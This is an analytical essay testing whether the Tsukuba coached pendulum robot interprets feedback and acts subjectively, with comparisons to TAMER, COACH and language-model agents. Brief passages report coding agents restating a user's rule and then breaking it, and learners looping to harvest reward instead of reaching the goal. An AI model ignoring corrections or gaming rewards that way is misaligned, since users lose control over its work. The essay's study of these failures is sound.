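# Whether a learning machine that interprets feedback acts subjectively

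## The question and the argument to be tested

At the University of Tsukuba in Japan, a robot arm with a pendulum at its end learns to swing the pendulum up and keep it balanced. A person watches and occasionally signals "good" or "bad". The signal doesn't specify which movement the person meant or what the arm should do instead. The arm's program first matches the signal to a stretch of movement from a fraction of a second earlier, then compares the signal with previous ones about similar movements. If the signals contradict one another, the program ignores the new one. If they agree, it revises its own standard of success, and the arm begins to move differently.

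Hirokawa and Suzuki (2010) called this way of training a robot "coaching" in *Coaching to Enhance the Online Behavior Learning of a Robotic Agent*. Two years later, the roboticist Kenji Suzuki and the philosopher Patrick Grüneberg used it to argue that the coached robot acts subjectively and that words such as "considers" and "interprets" properly apply to it.

The arm can also be described more plainly as running a program on incoming data, as a thermostat responds to a temperature reading, but with more steps in between. Both descriptions fit every movement the arm makes, but they differ on whether those steps amount to acting subjectively or only to processing data, which depends heavily on what "subjectively" means.

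In current philosophy, "subjectivity" usually refers to phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the creature. Grüneberg and Suzuki's *A lesson from subjective computing* (2012) sets experience aside and defines a system as subjective if it has autonomous relations to itself and to others. Such a system's input does not fully determine what it does, because the system can operate on that input and decide how to interpret it.

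### Learning from reward

The coached robot is a variant of a standard reinforcement learning machine, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. Engineers call the learner an "agent", meaning whatever selects the actions. A "reward" is a number, and the term does not imply pleasure.

Learning proceeds in a cycle. The learner registers a state, which for the pendulum is its angle and how fast it is turning, and then performs an action, here a movement of the arm's joint. The pendulum enters a new state and the learner receives a reward. A rule called the policy links states to actions, and the learner learns by improving that rule. Another rule, the reward function, assigns a number to each state or action and so defines what counts as success.

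The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as a measure of long-run performance. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect to accumulate from there onwards. For example, a pendulum swinging fast through its lowest point may earn no reward but still have high value, because its speed can carry it to the top. If it is upright but spinning fast, it earns a reward now but is about to swing away from the top.

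The designer supplies the rewards, but the learner has to estimate the values. A common method compares two successive estimates. Suppose the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is its current estimate of value and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The quantity δ measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the old estimate implied. The learner then shifts its estimate for s by a small fraction α of δ:

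V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

With V(s) = 2, r = 1, V(s′) = 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, δ is 1.7 and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.17. Over thousands of such steps, information about rewards spreads backwards from the states where the learner receives them to the states that lead there, and the policy increasingly favours actions that lead to high-value states. The estimates and the policy change throughout, but in the standard arrangement the reward function stays fixed because a designer wrote it beforehand.

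A reward function is harder to write than it looks. The simplest choice is to reward only the goal, giving 1 when the pendulum stands upright and 0 everywhere else. But if all the value estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, δ is also zero, so the learner has nothing to learn from and moves at random until it first reaches the goal. A pendulum that starts hanging straight down may need a run of well-timed pushes, each adding to the swing, and random pushes mostly work against one another. More generally, as *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, random exploration is unlikely to find a long, specific path to a reward in a reasonable time.

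How bad this gets depends on why the reward is rare. It may be rare because few actions earn it, or because it comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two causes in a mathematical model of a learner that pursues a target and earns substantial reward only by ending up close to it. The smallness of the target does most of the damage. For distant starting points, learning time grows roughly as

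exp(d²/2) / d²

where d is the learner's initial distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size (the width of the rewarded zone, widened by the learner's own random exploration). On their formula, a start six units away takes about nine thousand times as long as a start four units away. A late reward only adds a comparatively short phase in which the learner tidies up its path. Variety in the task from one attempt to the next can also soften the exponential slowdown into a polynomial one. The figures belong to a simple pursuit task and do not transfer to a pendulum. The mechanism does bear on it, though: a learner that starts far from a small rewarded region gets almost no signal about which way to go.

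The usual remedy is to give rewards along the way, such as a small one for every degree the pendulum rises. That takes careful design, and Grüneberg and Suzuki object that it limits the flexibility of the algorithm. Coaching replaces some of the advance design with a person's judgement during learning. The Tsukuba laboratory's project page, UTAIL's *Coaching Robots with Subjective Feedbacks*, contrasts coaching with "teaching", which needs an adequate evaluation function from the start. A coached robot learns the evaluation function along with the behaviour, and the page describes what it learns as "an internal model of human trainer", a phrase on which much of the philosophical argument depends.

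### Where the argument comes from

Grüneberg and Suzuki place the coached robot in a programme they call subjective computing, which aims to use what is known about human subjectivity, perception and social interaction to design algorithms and robots that work with people. They credit the idea to Kobori, Suzuki and colleagues (2005). In *Reinforcement Learning with temperature distribution based on likelihood function*, each state has its own "temperature", a setting for how randomly the learner acts there, which the learner adjusts from its successes and failures. The paper's abstract doesn't use the phrase "subjective computing" and presents the method as a way to reduce the number of parameters set by hand. This suggests that the philosophical reading came after the engineering.

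The philosophy came largely from Grüneberg, whose 2012 Berlin dissertation was on the contemporary philosopher Thomas Metzinger and on J. G. Fichte, a German idealist of the decades around 1800. Following Kant and Fichte, he and Suzuki ground subjectivity in activity. They hold that a subject structures its own reality and acts in it, within limits it did not choose. Fichte held that a summons (*Aufforderung*) from another subject calls forth a subject's free activity, and the paper builds on this idea when it treats intelligence as partly a product of social interaction.

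The joint work therefore had two purposes. The engineer wants to know whether borrowing features of human cognition solves a practical problem, in this case the missing reward function, and does not aim to explain subjectivity. The philosopher uses the robot to test a concept of subjectivity. Grüneberg and Suzuki adopt the view of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, that one can validate a concept by building a working system according to it. If a robot with a relation to itself and to a trainer learns better than one without these relations, they take this as confirmation of the relational concept of subjectivity. *An Approach to Subjective Computing* (Gruneberg and Suzuki 2014), a follow-up paper, offered the approach as a way to design robots with "more adaptive and flexible behavior".

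The 2012 paper comes from a congress held in Birmingham that July, which honoured Alan Turing, according to the call for papers (AISB/IACAP, 2012). In the proceedings, *38th Annual Convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence* (AISB, 2012), it directly follows Don Berkich's "Machine Intention".

Grüneberg and Suzuki call the robot "a basically subjective agent" but deny that it is a "full-blown human subject". They say full-blown subjectivity depends on further features such as natural language and "ethical addressability", roughly the standing of someone to whom others can address moral demands. They regard a general comparison between the robot and a human being as futile because the robot is undoubtedly less well equipped. Showing that the robot has little in common with a person therefore does not refute their claim.

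### The argument in five premises

Grüneberg and Suzuki do not number their steps. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their reasoning runs as follows.

1. The coached robot interprets the trainer's feedback; the feedback does not simply drive its behaviour.
2. The robot does this autonomously: it decides for itself whether and how far to change.
3. In doing so it relates to its own internal model of the trainer's evaluation, and this is a relation to itself.
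4. An autonomous relation to itself, together with a social relation to another, is enough for a system to act subjectively.
5. Mental words properly apply to whatever acts subjectively.

Conclusion: the coached robot acts subjectively, and the mental description of it is justified.

The claim about interpretation rests on two checks that the learner makes before a signal changes its behaviour, one for what the signal was about and one for whether it fits with earlier signals. Grüneberg and Suzuki contrast this with what they call direct world-coupling, in which events in the environment change the learner's behaviour automatically, as when a navigating robot meets an obstacle and changes direction. The coached robot interprets signals in addition to having this kind of coupling, since it is still a reinforcement learner and the pendulum's falls still affect its behaviour directly.

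They use "autonomously" to mean that the robot determines what happens to a feedback signal after receiving it. The robot is still subject to outside influence, because the trainer fixes whether the signal is positive or negative and the robot cannot alter that. They argue that the robot's autonomy depends on this constraint, since without any feedback it would have no criterion for evaluating its movements and so no basis for modifying its own learning.

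The third premise introduces the term "self-referentiality", by which Grüneberg and Suzuki mean that a system operates on its own internal states and that outside constraints do not completely govern these operations. In the robot, these states make up the evaluation model, its changeable estimate of how the trainer would judge its actions. Although the model is about the trainer, it is part of the robot, and the robot revises it. They therefore conclude that a robot working on this model is relating to itself.

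The first three premises describe one machine. The fourth states a general condition for subjectivity, which the robot meets only if it has both a self-relation and a social relation. The trainer provides the social relation. To show how natural the exchange between trainer and robot can become, Grüneberg and Suzuki cite a second experiment from Tsukuba, with a different robot and learning algorithm. UTAIL's *Coaching Robot Behavior* describes how, in that experiment, a wearable device records electrical signals from the trainer's facial muscles, and the robot receives smiles and frowns as feedback.

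The last premise concerns language. Grüneberg and Suzuki say that the robot "considers" what a signal was about, "observes" whether signals are consistent, "interprets" feedback and "reflects" it in what it learns. They intend these words as more than loose metaphors, and try to justify them by describing the robot at four levels, from the algorithm up to the mental vocabulary, and mapping each level onto the next.

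The conclusion follows if all five premises hold and their terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "autonomous" must mean the same thing in the general condition for subjectivity as in the description of the robot. Grüneberg and Suzuki stress that the robot is a "white box", a system whose designers can fully specify its parameters and internal operations, so hidden facts about the machine are unlikely to decide whether the argument succeeds. A critic can accept their entire account of the algorithm and still deny that checking a signal is interpreting it, or that revising a stored model is a relation to oneself. Another critic might grant both points but reject the general condition, because they think subjectivity requires experience.

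### Four cases for comparison

A definition of interpretation or autonomy meant to fit the coached robot may also fit far simpler devices, or may fit only people. Applying each concept to the same four systems helps show this. Grüneberg and Suzuki use two of these systems as contrasts. They treat the thermostat as a device that fulfils a function without being in any way mental, and the standard learner as a system that lacks the coached robot's relation to itself.

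- A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature drops below a set point and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A standard reinforcement learner, controlling the same arm and pendulum, improves its policy by trial and error under a reward function that its designer has fixed.
- The coached robot also learns by trial and error, but it revises its reward function from a trainer's "good" and "bad" signals after checking what each signal was about and whether it is consistent with earlier ones.
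- A present-day language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that takes instructions and corrections in ordinary language and carries out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing software.

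## How the coached robot works and what it achieved

Hirokawa (廣川) describes the robot's program in full in *人間機械系の相互作用特性の理解に基づく行動学習支援に関する研究*, a thesis on how people and machines can help each other learn. The program has two versions. One divides the pendulum's possible states into a grid of cells, and the other treats them as continuous. Both match a trainer's signal to earlier movement in the same way, but they use quite different rules to change the reward function, and only the grid version checks whether signals are consistent. Grüneberg and Suzuki rest their first premise partly on that check, so the support for it depends on which version they are describing.

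### Matching a signal to a movement

The arm has six joints, but the learner controls only the one in the upper arm. The trainer of the real arm views it on a screen with a camera on the back, and uses a pen to draw a circle over the arm's image for "good" or a cross for "bad". A program classifies the mark, and the robot receives the result wirelessly.

People need time to see a movement and react to it, so the pendulum has already moved by the time their signal arrives. To measure this delay, Hirokawa asked four men in their twenties to watch a continuous movement and respond as soon as they recognised a particular sequence. All four responded within a second, and their average delays were similar. Grüneberg and Suzuki give the range as 300 to 800 milliseconds.

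The program keeps a record of recent states. When a signal arrives at time t, it picks out the set

X = {x(t − T₂), …, x(t − T₁)}

where x is a state, T₁ is the shortest expected delay and T₂ the longest. With delays of 300 and 800 milliseconds, a signal that arrives 10 seconds into an attempt selects everything the pendulum did between 9.2 and 9.7 seconds. The program can then ignore the rest of the record, which saves computation.

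A pendulum moving at 200 degrees per second, a third of the highest speed in the grid version, swings through 100 degrees in half a second. A single signal therefore applies to a wide stretch of movement, and the trainer may have had only a small part of it in mind.

The window is also the same for every signal. Grüneberg and Suzuki note that a robot could in principle learn it, but in the experiment the engineers set it from the measured delays. The program looks back by a fixed amount rather than weighing several candidate movements and choosing the most likely one. This bears on whether the step counts as interpretation.

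Hirokawa took the two guiding ideas, contingency and consistency, from research on living learners. One source was behaviour analysis, which explains behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. It supplied the idea that learning depends on how closely a reward follows an action. The other source was attachment theory, which explains how infants develop through their bonds with carers. Inconsistent feedback is known to weaken learning, and Hirokawa expected it to do the same in machines modelled on animal learning.

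### The consistency check in the grid version

In the simulation, the grid has 36 divisions for angle and 20 for speed, 720 cells in all. The real arm uses a coarser grid of 180 cells.

After selecting the states in the window, the program fits a mixture of Gaussians to them. This is a sum of bell-shaped curves, which the program positions and scales to make the selected states as probable as possible. The resulting function P(x) is high for states like those in the window and close to zero elsewhere, so a signal applies to similar states as well as to the ones the pendulum passed through.

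The program then combines the functions from the past few signals:

r(x) = min over i in C of exp(−τᵢ/T) · Pᵢ(x)

Here C is the set of recent signals, τᵢ is the time since signal i, and T sets how fast signals fade. For each state, the program reduces the value each signal gives that state according to the signal's age, then keeps the smallest result as the reward. So a state earns a substantial reward only if every signal supports it.

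An example with invented numbers shows the effect of fading. Suppose the trainer has given three signals, 10 seconds ago, 5 seconds ago and just now, and T is 20 seconds. The fading factors are about 0.61, 0.78 and 1. The table gives P(x) before and after fading for three pendulum positions, measured in degrees from hanging straight down. The example leaves out the pendulum's speed.

| Signal | 30° | 60° | 150° |
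|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds old | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.24 | 0 → 0 |
| 5 seconds old | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.39 | 0 → 0 |
| New | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Reward (the smallest value) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0 |

The position at 60 degrees gets the highest reward because all three signals cover it. The newest signal also covers 150 degrees, but the two earlier ones don't, so that position gets no reward. If the newest signal covered 150 degrees by mistake, the mistake has created no reward.

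The same rule also lets one mistaken signal remove almost all of the reward that three good signals had built up. Suppose the trainer now draws a circle by accident while the pendulum is high up, and the resulting function is 0.60 at 150 degrees but only 0.01 at 60. The reward at 150 degrees stays at zero, as it should. But the reward at 60 degrees falls from 0.24 to 0.01, because the smallest value now comes from the accidental signal. It stays that low until the accidental signal is no longer among the recent ones.

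Grüneberg and Suzuki instead describe a robot that treats an inconsistent signal as irrelevant and leaves the reward function unchanged. The equation could come closer to this if C held only signals about similar movements, and Hirokawa does write of judging consistency "in similar situations" (類似した状況). But the thesis gives no rule for sorting signals by similarity. And if the program did sort them, the accidental signal would be in a group of its own, where no other signal would contradict it, and it would create a reward at 150 degrees.

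The equation also doesn't distinguish "good" from "bad", because P(x) depends only on which states fell within the window. The check can therefore detect that recent signals concern different states, but not that the trainer praised a movement and later criticised the same one. Yet Grüneberg and Suzuki use this second kind of conflict to explain the check. They say an action can't count as successful if the trainer has also judged it negatively. Hirokawa's code may have handled "bad" separately in this version, but the thesis gives no rule for it.

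If the trainer stops giving signals, the whole coached reward fades. In the example, another 20 seconds of silence would cut the reward at 60 degrees from 0.24 to 0.09. The learner's value estimates don't disappear at the same time, so its behaviour can continue for a while after the reward has faded.

The coached reward then enters the ordinary value update, next to a reward that the designer wrote beforehand:

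δ = r + r_init + γV(s′) − V(s)

Coaching therefore adds to a designed reward function, r_init, and leaves it in place.

### The continuous version

Without a grid, the program can't store a separate reward for every state. It represents the reward function as a sum of smooth bumps spread over the space of angles and speeds:

r(x) = r_init(x) + Σ wₖbₖ(x)

Each basis function bₖ is a bump that is highest at its centre and falls with distance from it. The weight wₖ sets the bump's height. Coaching changes the weights, so in this version they are the robot's evaluation model.

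When the trainer signals "good", the program works backwards through the states in the window, from the latest, xₙ, to the earliest, x₁. For each one it computes

δₖ = λⁿ⁻ᵏR + γr(xₖ) − r(xₖ₋₁)

and changes the weights of the bumps near that state in proportion to δₖ. R is the immediate reward that a "good" is worth, and λ, which is at most 1, reduces it for earlier states. If R is 1 and λ is 0.8 (again invented values), the latest state contributes 1, the one before it 0.8 and the next 0.64. The formula has the same shape as the value update, with estimates of reward in place of estimates of value. It produces a slope that rises in the direction the pendulum was moving, so a learner that repeats the movement collects more reward the further it gets.

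When the trainer signals "bad", the program finds every bump whose centre lies within a set distance of a state in the window and sets its weight to zero, without penalising any state. It does the same to the learner's value estimates and to the rule that chooses its actions, so the arm goes back to moving at random in that region. Hirokawa recommends the signal when the learner has settled into a habit that beats the nearby alternatives but falls short of the goal, and when the trainer wants to take back a mistaken "good".

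In these equations, the program never compares a new signal with earlier ones. A "good" triggers the same update, and a "bad" deletes the nearby weights, regardless of how many previous signals were the opposite. Earlier signals affect the program only through the weights they produced.

This is a problem for the argument about subjectivity. Grüneberg and Suzuki describe the robot as working in a continuous space of states and actions, but they also say it has a consistency check, quoting the 2010 paper by Hirokawa and Suzuki. The 2010 program may have had a check that the thesis leaves out of its continuous equations, or the philosophical description may combine features of two programs. If the thesis's continuous version is the right one, the claim that the robot interprets feedback has to rest on the fixed time window and on whatever the program does with the weights afterwards.

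Ordinary reinforcement learning continues at every step, whatever the trainer does. In the continuous version, one part of the program, the critic, estimates values, and another, the actor, chooses the joint command and adds random noise to try variations. When a step turns out better than the critic's estimate, the program makes the actor more likely to give that command again in similar states. The trainer's signals mostly affect this process indirectly, by changing what counts as better, but "bad" also directly erases part of the actor and the critic.

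### Results with the pendulum

Before testing coaching, Hirokawa checked how much the reward function matters by having the same learner attempt the task under three hand-designed reward functions. One gave rewards across the whole range of states, another only in certain regions, and the last only at the goal. Hirokawa measured how many seconds of each attempt the pendulum spent within 5 degrees of its target.

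The learner did far better with rewards everywhere than with rewards only at the goal. With goal-only rewards, it still hadn't managed the task after 100 attempts, though it was capable of it. Hirokawa attributes this failure to the lack of reward for the first small swings.

In the grid experiments, each attempt lasted 30 seconds and began with the pendulum hanging down. An attempt succeeded if the arm brought the pendulum to within 5 degrees of upright. The learner never succeeded without coaching, either in simulation or on the real arm, but it learned the task in both settings when coached.

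Hirokawa also tracked the reward function after 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 simulated attempts. The region of high reward moved gradually from the hanging position towards the upright one. This fits the equation, in which only the past few signals count. As the arm improved, the trainer approved of higher swings, so the region of high reward moved up too. The process was slow, since 3,000 attempts at 30 seconds each add up to 25 hours of simulated time.

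The continuous experiments used a stricter measure, the total time near upright in a 30-second attempt, so a pendulum that swung past the top without staying there scored very little. Three people each coached a simulated arm, and the results cover 100 attempts. The uncoached learner never got the pendulum up to the target angle. Two trainers produced large improvements, and the third produced no noticeable improvement.

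The sources disagree about what went wrong. Hirokawa writes that the third trainer concentrated on praising vigorous upward swings. The learner then spun the pendulum round and round and couldn't hold it upright. Grüneberg and Suzuki write that one instructor failed because "she gave too many negative feedbacks".

Both accounts could be true of the same trainer. Hirokawa observed that trainers in this experiment sometimes used "bad" to undo the effects of earlier praise. A trainer who had praised wild swinging might have tried to correct it this way. Because each "bad" deletes everything learned near half a second of movement, frequent use could erase learning faster than it accumulated. But neither source describes this happening, and the 2012 account, which draws on the 2010 paper, may concern a different trainer.

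The disagreement matters because it concerns whether the trainer or the program was at fault. If the trainer praised the wrong thing, the program did what the signals led it to do. If the trouble was criticism, the program was poor at learning from it, and Grüneberg and Suzuki concede in a footnote that it "could not process prevailing negative feedback". They nevertheless cite the failure as a sign that the robot "reflects" its instructors' coaching strategies. If Hirokawa's explanation is correct, the robot did so in a modest sense, because praise for hard swinging produced a reward function that favored hard swinging. In their Japanese journal article *教示者による学習支援に基づくエージェントのオンライン行動獲得*, the same two engineers, 廣川 and 鈴木 (2010), likewise reported that the learner could acquire different reward functions from a trainer's instructions.

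Hirokawa reports that coaching greatly improved learning on the real arm in the continuous version too, but the scale of this result is much smaller. The graph covers 20 attempts and its time axis ends at one second, compared with 20 seconds for the simulation. The real arm seems to have learned to bring the pendulum up, but hardly to keep it there.

The coached learner had some success and the uncoached learner had none, a difference that is hard to dismiss even with only three trainers in the continuous simulation. The cause of the difference is less clear. The coached learner received information from a person who could see how the task was going, and the uncoached learner received nothing comparable. Hirokawa didn't test a learner that receives the same signals but treats each as an immediate reward for whatever it is doing at that moment. The results therefore show that human guidance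 helped, but not how much the time window or the consistency check contributed. The missing comparison also affects the claim that the robot's better performance confirms a concept of subjectivity.

Systems that could have provided something close to the missing comparison already existed. Hirokawa discusses "socially guided machine learning", the work of Andrea Lockerd Thomaz and colleagues, in which a person's reward replaces the ordinary one. Hirokawa objects that such systems do not estimate the intention behind the signals or build it into the evaluation function. That is a reason to expect coaching to do better, and an experiment could have tested whether it does.

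Hirokawa limits the method to tasks in which the learner can move smoothly and continuously from the starting state to the goal, such as swinging a pendulum. A task that requires passing through particular intermediate states, such as fetching a key before opening a door, doesn't qualify as a whole, though coaching might still help with each part.

### Training a humanoid with smiles and frowns

Grüneberg and Suzuki illustrate social interaction with an experiment from *Coaching robot behavior using continuous physiological affective feedback* (Gruebler, Berenz and Suzuki, 2011), in which a trainer taught a robot to choose the right action when it encountered an object. As Grüneberg and Suzuki describe it, the humanoid robot had to hand red balls to the trainer and throw green ones away. During each action, the trainer smiled to confirm what the robot was doing or frowned to correct it.

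The trainer wore a sensor that read facial expressions, so the robot did not need to see the trainer's face. The sensor took its readings from the side of the head, where the skin moves little and signals from several muscles mix. According to KAKEN's *Facial Expression Reading for Describing and Augmenting Interaction*, a record in a Japanese database of research grants, the device separated these signals with a statistical method called independent component analysis, then used a neural network to recognise the expression. Unlike a camera, it works in poor light and from any angle.

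element14's *Using smiles and frowns to teach robots how to behave*, an engineering community's summary of a magazine report, identifies the robot as a Nao, a small commercial humanoid, and puts the recognition rate for smiles and frowns at over 97 per cent. The researchers also compared the device with a manual dial. Users made mistakes with the dial but never confused smiling with frowning. The robot was slow and hesitant at first and sped up as it gained experience.

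The laboratory modelled the procedure on how children learn from their parents. According to UTAIL, a child at first tries out actions without judging them, then learns from the parents' praise or reproach which ones are worth repeating. The robot likewise needed no explanation of the colour rule.

Grüneberg and Suzuki report that the robot sorted the last two balls without help. This result alone is weak evidence of learning, because a robot choosing at random between handing over each ball and throwing it away would get both right a quarter of the time. The comparison with the dial is more relevant to the experiment's goal, which was to find an easy and reliable way for people to give feedback.

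Grüneberg and Suzuki think the two experiments can complement each other, despite their different learning algorithms, because both rely on signals with only two values. That is reasonable if the point is only that a smile can carry the same information as a button. But when they analyse the arm, they describe its positive and negative signals as a smile and a frown and say its trainer gives "affective feedback". The trainers in Hirokawa's experiments with the real arm actually gave feedback by drawing circles and crosses on a screen.

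## When processing feedback counts as interpreting it

When a trainer at Tsukuba drew on the screen, a classifier first identified the mark as a circle or a cross, which is decoding. The robot's program then matched the resulting "good" or "bad" to a stretch of movement, which is assignment, and the grid version compared it with other recent signals, which is filtering. A human learner would probably also try to infer what the trainer meant, since praise for a swing might be about its height, its speed or simply trying something new.

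People call all four of these "interpretation", so the first premise can be true in one sense and false in another. Grüneberg and Suzuki mean assignment and filtering, the two checks their first premise depends on.

Decoding is too common to support the premise, since even a thermostat turns a sensor reading into "too cold". Standard reinforcement learners also do assignment, passing credit for a reward back to the states that led to it, yet Grüneberg and Suzuki use such a learner as their example of a system whose behaviour changes automatically. The coached robot assigns credit more selectively because it allows for the trainer's reaction time, but this is a more accurate version of the same process. Most of the contrast therefore depends on filtering, which the equations for the continuous version don't include.

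The coached robot does not infer what the trainer meant, because its program does not represent different things a trainer might want. Its engineers nevertheless describe their method as estimating the trainer's intention. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, distinguishes the form of a signal from its intention, which is what the signal means for the robot's past and future behaviour. A smile might approve of what a robot has just done or encourage what it is about to do, but the coached robot always applies the signal to its past behaviour.

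### Reward, value or comment

The simplest way to build a human signal into a reinforcement learner is to add it to the reward from the environment:

R = R_environment + R_human

The learner then treats approval like any other reward, as something to collect more of.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use the signal this way. Eighteen participants taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages with a mouse. They could click on an object to show that a message was about that object. The instructions said that messages were feedback, but 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's messages were positive, and most participants favoured praise well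 before Sophie was behaving correctly. All but one participant still taught Sophie the task, so a learner can evidently succeed even if it doesn't treat every signal as its teacher meant it.

In other cases the mistake ruins the lesson. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, imagine a dog called Fido whose owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. To put invented numbers on this, let a biscuit be worth 1, a step back earn nothing, and each step of delay reduce a biscuit's worth by a factor of 0.9. From the last spot before the door, going in earns 1 and ends the walk. Stepping back and forward again for ever earns

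0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.7

so a dog that simply maximises biscuits never goes in. With these numbers, the owner would have to punish each backward step by more than 0.71 to stop it. An owner who means the biscuit as "yes, that way" has no reason to think of this.

Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs and learning algorithms. They found that the trainers had a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate which actions were right, even though such feedback can create cycles like Fido's.

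Something similar may have happened to the Tsukuba trainer whose praise for hard swings left the pendulum spinning. The program accumulates coached reward, so it can get more by sending the pendulum over the top and round again. The trainer presumably wanted the pendulum higher and didn't care how many times it swung.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a framework called TAMER that avoids Fido's problem. As *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains, it assumes that trainers have already taken long-term consequences into account. The learner estimates H(s, a), the approval it would get for action a in state s, and chooses

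argmaxₐ H(s, a)

which is the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, so it gains nothing by going back for more. In effect, it takes the trainer's signal as an estimate of the action's long-run value.

But if a signal is an estimate of a fixed value, a weak "good" can count against the action it rewards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with a wheeled robot running TAMER. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when a ball was in view, then trained it to move forward when a cylinder was in view. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. Suppose the burst of rewards had raised its estimate for staying to 5, while its estimate for moving was 3. A single reward of 1 could pull the estimate for staying down to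 2.6, making the robot less likely to stay.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a signal is better understood as a comment on how an action compares with what the learner currently does. Their formula for this is the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of carrying on as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 5. If the learner nearly always chooses the action worth 1, a trainer should praise the one worth 2, because it is 1 better than usual. Once the learner usually chooses the action worth 5, the trainer should criticise the one worth 2, because it is now 3 worse than usual. The algorithm built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is unrelated to the Tsukuba robot. It makes an action more likely after a positive signal and less likely after a negative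 one.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback like this by asking participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. On its final attempt, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants whose dog had earlier walked straight across the forbidden squares gave the first step of this route a median score of +24, on a scale from −50 to 50. The median was −23.5 among those whose dog had taken the roundabout route before, and −18 among those whose dog had taken the best route.

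This result raises a problem for the coached robot's filter as Grüneberg and Suzuki describe it. A trainer may praise a low swing early on and criticise it once the arm can do better. These signals are consistent, but the filter would treat them as contradictory and discard the criticism. The dog experiment concerns one step of one simple task, so it can't show how often this would happen with a pendulum, but it does show that agreement with earlier signals is a poor test of a signal's reliability.

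COACH also did better than TAMER on the wheeled robot, learning all five behaviours while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users.

Ho and colleagues also describe a learner that does infer what the teacher wants. It considers several behaviours the teacher might be trying to teach and updates their probabilities:

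P(π | h) ∝ P(π) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π)

Here π is a candidate behaviour, h is the history so far, and fᵢ is the signal that followed action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Suppose such a learner controlled the pendulum and began by giving equal probability to "swing hard" and "get upright and stay there". A "good" for a strong early swing is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. Then the pendulum flies over the top and the trainer signals "bad". If that signal has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, the second becomes 90 per cent likely. The earlier "good" now looks like praise for gaining height. The coached robot can't reinterpret an old signal in this way.

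### What a language-model agent does with a comment

Unlike a cross on a screen, a written comment can explain what was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared language models' revisions with and without users' comments. In data from real conversations, comments increased the rate at which models fixed the problem by 16 to 27 per cent. The models were using information they hadn't found themselves.

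In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an addition to coding agents that handles comments such as "clean temporary files before finishing". It first checks whether a message contains a correction that should outlast the current task. It then uses the recent conversation to identify what the user was referring to, and determines whether the correction applies everywhere or only to one project. If the meaning or scope is still unclear, the resulting rule stays inactive. These steps cover assignment, filtering and some inference about what the user meant. Unlike the coached robot, which identifies a signal's target from its timing, this system uses the content of the message and the conversation around it.

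Even so, an agent that has a correction may not follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 checks drawn from real coding sessions. The agents complied 31.6 per cent of the time without the users' rules, 55.0 per cent when given all the rules, and 70.1 per cent when given rules that the system could check during the work. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

A comment may also be clear but false. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision rule for agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one case, a simulated user corrects the agent, saying that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The agent has no evidence either way, so accepting and rejecting the correction each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking the user carries a penalty of 0.25 and looking carries a penalty of 0.10, so the agent opens the cabinet.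 It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

This agent filters feedback better than the coached robot because it compares the signal with the world, not just with other signals. But the test supplied each claim in a standard form, so the agent never had to work out what the user meant. An agent can be good at filtering or inference without being good at both, so success at one is no evidence of the other.

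Language models can also handle feedback without reading it in any useful sense. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models that call software tools and found that they became more likely to repeat a failed call after the call and its error message appeared in the record of their work. On 19 per cent of items, the model's top choice was an exact copy of the failed call, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the text, and the error message made little difference. In one test, on repairing code, the message did push models slightly away from the faulty program, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

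### Testing for interpretation

A good test of interpretation should count a human pupil as interpreting feedback and exclude a light switch. One plausible condition is that the same signal can change learners differently, depending on their history. Another is that the learner can misread the signal. There must also be a standard by which the reading is wrong, and the learner must be sensitive to it, so that a mistake can change how it reads later signals.

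The first two conditions are easy enough that a debounced switch meets them. When someone presses a button, its metal contacts bounce and produce a burst of pulses. A debounced switch ignores pulses that come too soon after the first, so the same pulse can count or not depending on what came just before it. The switch can also be wrong, because it registers only one press when someone presses twice in quick succession. It doesn't meet the third condition, because it goes on doing the same thing however often this mistake occurs.

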